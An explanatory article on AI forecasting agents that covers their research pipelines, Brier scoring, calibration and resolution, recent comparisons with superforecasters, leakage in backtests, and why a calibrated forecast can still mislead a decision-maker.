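# Over-reliance on AI forecasting agents and the biases of their evidence sources

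## What is an AI forecasting agent, and how are its forecasts scored?

An AI forecasting agent is a language-model system that searches for evidence on a question about the future and returns a probability. The simplest agents are ordinary chat models with a web search tool. Specialised companies sell more elaborate ones, which run several lines of research at once and reconcile the results. Traders use agents to bet on prediction markets, and developers enter them in forecasting tournaments against people.

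Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a July 2026 run of a forecasting agent made by the company FutureSearch. The blogger had heard of a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, and asked the agent how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the agent had started three subagents (helper processes with their own research tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%. Its stated reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of work on vaccines have failed, the project's own roadmap puts products at least five to seven years away, and few people will keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. It also gave the reason that even a real halving would be hard to prove, because the United States does not routinely count colds. The answer cited 212 sources and cost $8.

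A rival agent from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the wording. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the forecasts are accurate, since all three may have relied on the same public record and the outcome will not be known until 2040.

Hardly anyone will check 212 sources before using a forecast that took five minutes to get, so a decision-maker can easily give it more weight than the agent's record supports. The sources may also be slanted, copied from one another or planted, and the final percentage does not show this. Each problem makes the other worse, because biased sources do the most harm when nobody checks the forecast, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who would suspect a human forecaster of bias may be slower to suspect a machine.

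### From question to probability

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information available when the agent makes the forecast. The agent starts from the question, takes an action such as a search or a calculation, adds the result to its working memory, and repeats until it issues a probability. A chat model that answers straight from memory is the simplest case, with one step and no search.

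Later systems build on the sequence of steps in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues. The sequence begins with a question that has a deadline and a rule for deciding what counts, so that someone can settle it afterwards. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, the documentation for the company's current product, advises users to copy a prediction market's rules word for word, because clauses that look like boilerplate often determine how the question resolves.

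The model then writes search queries. Halawi and colleagues had it write some from the question itself and others from sub-questions. For an election, the question itself leads to searches for polls, while the sub-questions bring in campaign finances and the economy. Evidence missed at this step is hard to recover later. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-stalled recycling and reuse bill by the end of 2025. The agent ran 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure, and none on COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. It put the probability at 30%, but the house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

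The next step is retrieval, in which the agent finds documents and selects which ones to read. In the 2024 system, news services returned articles for each query, and a cheap model rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system discarded the low-rated articles, summarised the rest with the question in view, and passed the top-ranked summaries to the forecasting model. Because the filter rates relevance rather than reliability, a false report that bears directly on the question would easily pass.

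An agent can also lose important information when it summarizes or takes notes, as in another case from Liptay and colleagues. The question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a new nationwide strike of at least a week between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on October 13, two days too early to count. The agent gave a probability of 72%, and 75% on a second run. Its main evidence was the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet again before deciding when to begin an indefinite strike. The agent paraphrased this reservation in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning. The union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December,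 and no qualifying strike took place. The press reports contained nothing false, but the agent mistook a bargaining position for a plan, and readers could not tell from the 72% alone that the forecast rested largely on one interested party's rhetoric.

Newer agents search and read in a loop, using each result to choose the next query. A typical run in these tests took five or six minutes and 10–20 tool calls. The agent looked at 50–300 search snippets and read only 5–20 pages in full. Searching more widely seems to help. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that bots in a late-2025 tournament tended to score higher when they drew on more research providers (a correlation of 0.42).

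Two runs on the same question can produce very different forecasts, because the model's output is partly random and different searches turn up different evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran an agent five times on whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent lowered its forecast from 50% to 5%, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% when it found the US president's executive order, then finished at 28% after concluding that the site used static map images that editors rarely update. The agent missed that point in the other four runs, and the mean forecast of all five was 57%. The site did not display the name in time.

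Most systems make several forecasts and combine them. Halawi and colleagues used a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme answers. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that makes ten independent forecasts per question. When they asked a language model simply to read the ten and settle on a number, it gave too much weight to the outliers and did worse than the plain average. It did better as a supervisor that looked for disagreements, ran further searches to resolve them, and changed the average only when highly confident. Murphy tried a version of the supervisor on another set of questions and found it worse than the average, so the gain may depend on the system around it. Averaging reduces the scatter between runs, but neither averaging nor a supervisor's reweighting can remove an error that all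 the runs share.

The last step is to adjust the number. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so many systems apply a statistical correction that moves their forecasts away from it. Some also cap the result. FutureSearch keeps every yes-or-no forecast between 3% and 97%, so a 3% forecast can mean a chance of one in thirty or one in ten thousand, which is a large difference for anyone planning for rare disasters. FutureSearch then compares each new forecast with patterns from thousands of earlier ones and revises it for consistency, unless the user switches this off.

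### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A 70% forecast scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The Nigerian strike did not happen, so the 72% forecast scored 0.52, while a stronger agent that Liptay and colleagues built gave 30% and scored 0.09. The 7% forecast on colds will score either 0.005 or 0.865 in 2040, but judging whether 7% was sensible takes an average over many questions.

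Squaring the error has a useful consequence. Suppose the true probability of an event is q. A forecaster who answers p can then expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can avoid it. On events with a true probability of 70%, even a forecaster who knows that probability scores 0.21 on average. One set of questions may therefore be harder than another, so Brier scores from different sets are not comparable.

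The first term also explains why small differences between averages matter. An agent that is ten percentage points off the true probability on every question loses 0.01 on average. An agent that is exactly right on 24 questions out of 25 and fifty points off on the last loses the same amount. A decision-maker who only needs a forecast for that last question would get a much worse one from the second agent, but the average score does not show this difference.

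With this measure one can put a value on the steps of the pipeline. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, Alur and colleagues compared versions of their system:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of several forecasts, no search | 0.1230 |
| One forecast, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten, with search | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
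| The same, with statistical correction | 0.1076 |

Search seems to help only modestly here, but it made a large difference on 64 questions from live prediction markets. The system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. Forecasts about current events therefore depend heavily on what the search returns. As a measure of current accuracy, FutureSearch reports a score of 0.112 for its best agent on 2,015 yes-or-no questions that it ran between June and August 2026.

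### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes a long record of forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave ten events a 70% chance each, it would not be unusual for as few as five or as many as nine to happen.

Expected calibration error summarizes calibration in one number. Forecasts with similar probabilities are grouped together, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighted by group size. For example, an agent might give 10% to 60 events, of which 9 happen (15%), and 70% to another 40, of which 24 happen (60%). The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Murphy reports 0.083 for an agent on 80 questions. The result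 depends somewhat on the choice of groups, and forecasts that are too high can cancel out others in the same group that are too low.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case. If 15% of events of a given kind happen, that frequency is their base rate. A forecaster who gives every such event a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero and an average Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275. But these forecasts do not distinguish events that will happen from those that won't.

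What is missing is resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Suppose a second forecaster picks out 20 of 100 such events and gives them 50%, and 10 of them happen. The other 80 get 6.25%, and 5 happen. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated too, but scores 0.097. The general relation is

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + b(1 − b)

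where b is the base rate. The calibration term is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, and resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the base rate. In the example resolution is 0.031, which is the whole of the improvement from 0.1275 to 0.097.

When Liptay and colleagues compared four leading models on questions from late 2025, xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated but the least accurate. It had a calibration term of 0.003, a resolution of 0.039 and a Brier score of 0.165. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly worse calibration term, 0.005, but a higher resolution, 0.073, and a better Brier score, 0.131. Liptay and colleagues compare Grok to a meteorologist who gives London's usual chance of rain every day and never looks at the radar. The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, since Grok's resolution is well above zero. Still, a vendor who advertises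 only calibration leaves out resolution, which a buyer also needs to know.

Base rates are a good starting point for a forecast, but they are not enough once circumstances have changed. The agent that gave Brazil's bill a 30% chance based its forecast on the bill's own history, a year in which votes were scheduled but never held.

### Superforecasters and market prices

A Brier score means little without a comparison on the same questions, so researchers compare agents with superforecasters and the general public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. They are rare and tend to beat even the averaged forecast of a crowd, but, as Alur and colleagues note, their skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. Subject experts often forecast poorly in their own area. Part of the skill can be taught. In a randomised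 trial, training in principles drawn up by the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, improved people's accuracy by 6–12%. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.111 and that of the general public scored 0.145.

The other benchmark is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance values the contract at 40 cents. That trader buys at 30 cents, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks the chance is 20% sells. Observers read the resulting price as a probability, so 30 cents means 30%. This is only approximate because fees and the cost of tying up money also affect what traders will pay.

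Prices react quickly to news. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would release its model Grok 4 just after July 4, and the market's probability of a release before the end of the year jumped to 95–99%. Traders trusted the announcement almost completely, even though Musk was an interested party. Their trust was justified in this case because he controlled the release and the contract left nearly six months for delays.

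## How accurate are AI forecasters, and on which questions?

At the end of 2026, the best AI forecasting agents are about as accurate as strong human forecasters on clearly worded questions that resolve within weeks or months. The main evidence comes from two ongoing comparisons, ForecastBench and FutureEval, in which agents forecast events that have not yet happened. There is little evidence either way for most other kinds of question.

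### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 questions per round. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates about published data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

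The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July, AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary table for those questions. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions rely more on looking up data and working out base rates, where machines have an obvious advantage. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

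The "indistinguishable" results are consistent with equal accuracy, but a modest real gap could easily produce them too. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were 0.14 to 0.16.

The comparison is also indirect, because the humans and the current systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters all made their forecasts on July 21, 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since resolved. To put forecasters on one scale, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's score on the same questions. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted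 score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. The difference of 0.0047 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the superforecasters alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

This adjustment would be unfair if one side had more of the questions on which the market is easy to beat. Dominus reports that correcting for the mix of questions moves the superforecasters' score only to −0.0179. The bigger weaknesses of the human baseline are its age and its small number of questions.

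### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct test, described in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selected for their record on the site, answered 99 of the questions it also gave to bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones would not affect the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

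The score for each question is

100 × ln(b / p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table turns each season's average into an example, showing the bots' equivalent of a 70% forecast by the professionals.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Equivalent of 70% |
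|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 69.8% |

The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is no evidence that they were better (p = 0.935). The table's approximate summer interval, calculated from that p-value, is wider than the spring one. The improvement since mid-2025 is far too large to be noise, but the further narrowing of the gap between spring and summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

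People still did better than bots in the individual rankings. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and an agent from Preseen came third. An AI won the summer Cup, the first AI victory in the tournament, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On August 20, a bot called laertes was in the lead and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten points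 out that with so few questions, luck has a large effect on who wins. The five places in the top ten are therefore better evidence of AI forecasting skill than the victory.

### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*, arguing that the benchmark compares constantly improving machines with people who forecast once, in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials, teams consistently beat individuals.

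The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". It also says that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that they are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than outperforming them. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

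FutureEval addresses much of the objection, because its professionals make fresh forecasts every season and can confer. In its July reply, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results have since made that argument outdated. Those results do not show how the bots would perform against a superforecasting team that revises its forecasts for months, because FutureEval scores each question at a single moment.

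Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench's questions is harder to dismiss, because its own clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks on which data are sparse. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which anyone can settle from a sports database. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. Entrants can also see a recent market price, and some may simply copy it. Good Judgment has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its own client work, but it admits that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

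The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. By Good Judgment's account, the system matched the market, and superforecasters beat both. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on one question by only 0.0064, and the Fed meets just eight times a year, so the test covers few questions.

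The other, more recent result comes from Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races, and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better). These scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted; a Republican win would change them to 0.108 and 0.130. Superforecasters can evidently still beat a market, but the comparison included no AI agent.

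### Why backtests flatter a system

Many earlier claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from backtests, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes researchers already know, supposedly using only information from before a cutoff date. Backtests give results in hours instead of months. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster was backtested when it scored 0.1076 against superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better). The AIA Forecaster's developers detected leaked information from after the cutoff in 1.65% of search results. Another system appeared to beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952, but only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. The result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

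Outcomes can leak into a test through the model's training data. A language model trained on text from 2025 may have been trained on reports of a 2024 event it is asked to predict. Researchers try to avoid this by testing only on events after the model's stated training cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that these dates are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no knowledge of later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping and gave the correct date. They caution that this might have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.

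Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test this in *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper. They give a model economic statistics for, say, May 2005, tell it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and ask for the US interest rate a year ahead. Then they repeat the request with the same statistics and instruction, but move the forecast date to well after the model's release. If the model follows the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match, because it has no other information that could make them differ. None of the models they tested passed. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that models cannot reliably tell which of their own knowledge dates from after the cutoff. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found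 a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know the outcome.

Search is another source of leaks. Most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to keep out later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 resolved questions, fetching some 100 pages for each. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

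Some pages had changed since their publication date. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. Even an omission could reveal information. A CNN timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war, which helps to answer whether one would start by 2024.

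El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as without search and barely better than answering 50% every time. With pages containing major leaks, its score was 0.108. This suggests that leakage alone can make a nearly useless forecaster look like a superforecaster. But the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the distortion in a typical backtest should be smaller.

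Even the choice of questions in a backtest can reveal answers to the system being tested. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Its inclusion in a 2025 backtest implies that the answer is no, because backtests use only resolved questions and a "yes" could not have resolved before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 study had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another dataset were trivial for the same reason.

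Researchers can reduce leakage. Murphy uses a date filter, a language model that checks each page for later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on the sites used to settle the questions. These measures do not guarantee that statistics appear as they stood at the time, because agencies revise them. Live tests avoid all of these leaks, so the 2026 results are much stronger evidence than the earlier claims.

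### Where the record is thin

Live tests tend to be limited to short-range questions because researchers must wait for the outcomes. Every question in FutureEval's spring season resolved between January and May 2026. Cassi's ForecastBench entry is dated May 10, so the July announcement was probably based on questions that resolved within about ten weeks.

An agent released in 2026 cannot yet have a live record on horizons beyond a year, so the 7% forecast for halving US colds by 2040 has no comparable track record behind it. Backtests are also least trustworthy at long horizons. To test a five-year forecast today, a researcher would need a cutoff in 2021. El Lahib and colleagues found information from after the cutoff in 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 cutoffs, compared with 27% for 2025 cutoffs. A current model has also probably read about the outcome in training.

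Accuracy on rare crises is hard to measure. Suppose the true chance of a banking crisis this year is 5% and an agent gives 1%. The error worsens the agent's expected score by (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016, about a third of the small gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. The difference between 1% and 5% would matter a great deal to a bank deciding how much capital to hold, but a tournament would need hundreds of similar questions to detect it. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards the view that the Fed would stop raising rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

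Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a result is if they adopt a particular policy. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but would improve gradually, and they expected to have a better measure within a few months. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because they can only be checked if the condition comes true.

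Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a reader who takes it as an estimate of cause and effect. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 40% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy a year later is 70% after a weak start and 20% after a strong one. The correct forecast of a bad economy is then 53% if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses, even though the result of the election has no effect on the economy. The forecasts differ because a weak economy before the election makes both an opposition victory and a bad economy a year later more likely.

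An agent could in principle tell causal questions from conditional ones by forecasting many combinations of background conditions, and Alexander knows of at least one company that tries this. There are no studies of how well it works. Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise in the real world, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the result. The game should show whether agents can make the distinction, though good results there may not carry over to real policy.

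AI progress seems to be unusually hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little, but Alexander argues that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts disagree that AI progress is especially hard to forecast.

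AI forecasters are also less impressive on numerical series than the dataset results suggest. A system that beats superforecasters on questions about share prices or inflation may not beat a statistical model built for the purpose. Xu and colleagues find no established advantage for language models in extrapolating such series. They cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

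### What parity means for a user

If a question resembles those in the tournaments, parity is a good reason to use a leading agent's forecast as a first estimate. The alternative may be a team of superforecasters, which Alexander says would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The question needs a near deadline and a clear rule for settling it, which even experienced question writers can fail to provide. Metaculus had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament.

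The result does not hold for every agent. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer tournament into one team, it scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as far behind as the top ten had been in 2024. Alexander estimates that general-purpose chat models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so users have reason to ask for the record of the particular agent and version they are offered.

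An AI forecaster can match the best humans and still be wrong. For example, the human and AI forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem were both wrong.

Forecasters with equal average scores can still disagree widely on single questions. The interval for FutureEval's spring season implies that the score varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Where the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a bot forecast of 58% or 84% would not have been unusual. If an agent and a good human forecaster differ by that much, their similar track records give no reason to prefer either forecast, so the user has to look at the evidence behind each.

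## Can a calibrated forecaster still mislead a decision-maker?

A calibrated forecaster can still mislead a decision-maker, because calibration is an average over a set of questions, while a decision-maker usually faces one question of a particular kind. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 events a 10% chance, and 100 of them happen. The agent is perfectly calibrated on this set. But suppose 900 of the events were routine, of which 54 happened (6%), and 100 were crises, of which 46 happened (46%). The agent slightly overestimated the probability of the routine events and badly underestimated that of the crises, and the errors cancel out in the total.

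For someone who picks one of the 1,000 events at random and knows nothing else about it, 10% is the best possible forecast. But decision-makers tend to want a forecast when something looks unusual, and they often know that they are facing a crisis. In a crisis, 10% is 36 percentage points too low.

The example also shows that calibration depends on the mix of questions. If crises made up 30% of the events instead of 10%, then 18% of all events would happen, and the same agent, still giving each event a 10% chance, would be poorly calibrated.

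### The cost-loss rule

What the error costs depends on the decision. Suppose that protection against an event costs C and prevents a loss of L. Doing nothing loses L with probability p, which is pL on average, so protection is the cheaper choice when

p > C / L

With a cost of 1 million and a loss of 5 million, the threshold is 20%. A decision-maker who relies on the agent's 10% therefore never pays for protection. Over the 100 crises, inaction loses 46 × 5 = 230 million, while protection every time would have cost 100 million. For the routine events, doing nothing is the right choice:

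| Policy | Routine events (millions) | Crises (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect, as the 10% implies | 270 | 230 | 500 |
| Always protect | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Protect in crises only | 270 | 100 | 370 |

An agent that gave 6% to the routine events and 46% to the crises would be no better calibrated than the original. Its Brier score would improve from 0.090 to 0.076, and a user who followed it would lose about a quarter less.

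The agent's error in the crises matters only to users whose threshold is between 10% and 46%. A user with a threshold of 50% shouldn't protect in crises or routine events, and one with a threshold of 5% should protect in both. For a user with a threshold of 8%, the 10% forecast leads to spending on protection in routine events, where it isn't worth it. Users can't tell from an accuracy score which of these positions they are in.

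The rule assumes that protection works completely and that only average losses matter. If protection prevents only half the loss, the threshold in the example rises to 40%. If a single loss would bankrupt a company, the company should protect against it at a lower probability than the rule implies.

A trader who chooses a model for its calibration can still lose money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) evaluated five models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. All five were better calibrated than the market, but even the top-ranked model, GPT-5, failed to break even on bets based on its forecasts. This is a hard test, because the market price already reflects what other traders know, and 76% of the events were in sports.

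### Calibration by topic

Calibration seems to vary considerably between topics, but most of the measurements are rough. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested several models without web search on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 in each of six topics. GPT-5's expected calibration error was 0.09 in geopolitics, 0.17 in politics, 0.20 in both finance and entertainment, 0.23 in technology and 0.26 in sports.

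Chance could explain much of this variation. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 25 questions, five each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With so few questions in each group, the observed frequencies will rarely match the forecasts, and the expected calibration error will be about 0.15 on average. GPT-5's error of 0.09 in geopolitics is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. Its 0.26 in sports suggests miscalibration, but 25 questions are too few to confirm it.

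Some of the other figures probably reflect a scoring mistake. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than forecasting 50% every time. The likely explanation is that the model stated its confidence in its own answer, which was often "no", and that the researchers scored this number as the probability of "yes".

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with the market on 150 Kalshi questions, 30 in each of five topics. It measured accuracy rather than calibration alone. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's overall Brier score was 7% worse than the market's. Its score was 29% better on sports and 16% better on macroeconomics, but 38% worse on politics and 61% worse on finance. A user with a political question would learn little from the overall figure. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact percentages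 deserve little weight.

When Claude and the market disagreed by more than 20 percentage points, Claude's relative accuracy depended on the market price. Claude was more accurate than the market in 81% of 68 disagreements when the price was within ten points of 50%, but in only 20% of 81 when it was within ten points of 0 or 100%. A decision-maker might find a forecast that contradicts a strong consensus especially valuable, but on these questions such forecasts were usually less accurate than the market.

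### What recalibration can and cannot correct

Alur and colleagues give an example of the hedging towards 50% that statistical corrections are meant to undo. The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. Because the record had stood for 14 years, the model estimated that it had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. The model then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

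Their correction replaces each forecast p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a = √3, or about 1.73. This raises the odds, p / (1 − p), to the power a. An exponent above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and an exponent below 1 moves them towards it:

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 22% | 10% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 92% |

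The formula is a special case of Platt scaling, a standard method that fits the exponent and a second constant to past results. Alur and colleagues took the exponent from earlier research to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. When they instead fitted the correction to older questions from Halawi and colleagues, it improved the Brier score a little over half as much (to 0.1104 instead of 0.1076).

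The correction adds no evidence, because its only input is the forecast. Two events with the same forecast still have the same forecast after the correction, and the ranking of events never changes. The correction can therefore improve the calibration term of the Brier score but not the resolution. In the invented example, a correction fitted to all 1,000 events would leave the 10% forecast unchanged, because 10% of the events happened. Alur and colleagues' formula would lower it to 2.2% for both crises and routine events, which is further from the truth for the crises and hardly any closer for the routine events.

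The correction also makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%. The formula would have lowered the agent's 30% forecast for Brazil's recycling bill to 19%, and the bill passed. The correction can also reverse a decision. A user who takes protective action when the risk is above 20% would act on the original 22% forecast but not on the corrected 10%. Which choice is better depends on whether the agent's forecasts for that kind of event are too close to 50%, and an average over all kinds of questions doesn't establish that.

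*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which describes the agent in the "Gulf of America" example, addresses part of this problem by adjusting forecasts separately for each source of questions. The model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database that supplied questions about temperatures, so a single correction for both would have made the forecasts for one of them worse. The separate adjustments clearly helped a simple version that had base rates but no search, though they made no significant difference to the full agent. The same method could in principle give crises their own adjustment, if there were enough resolved crises to fit it.

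### Repeated runs and changes over time

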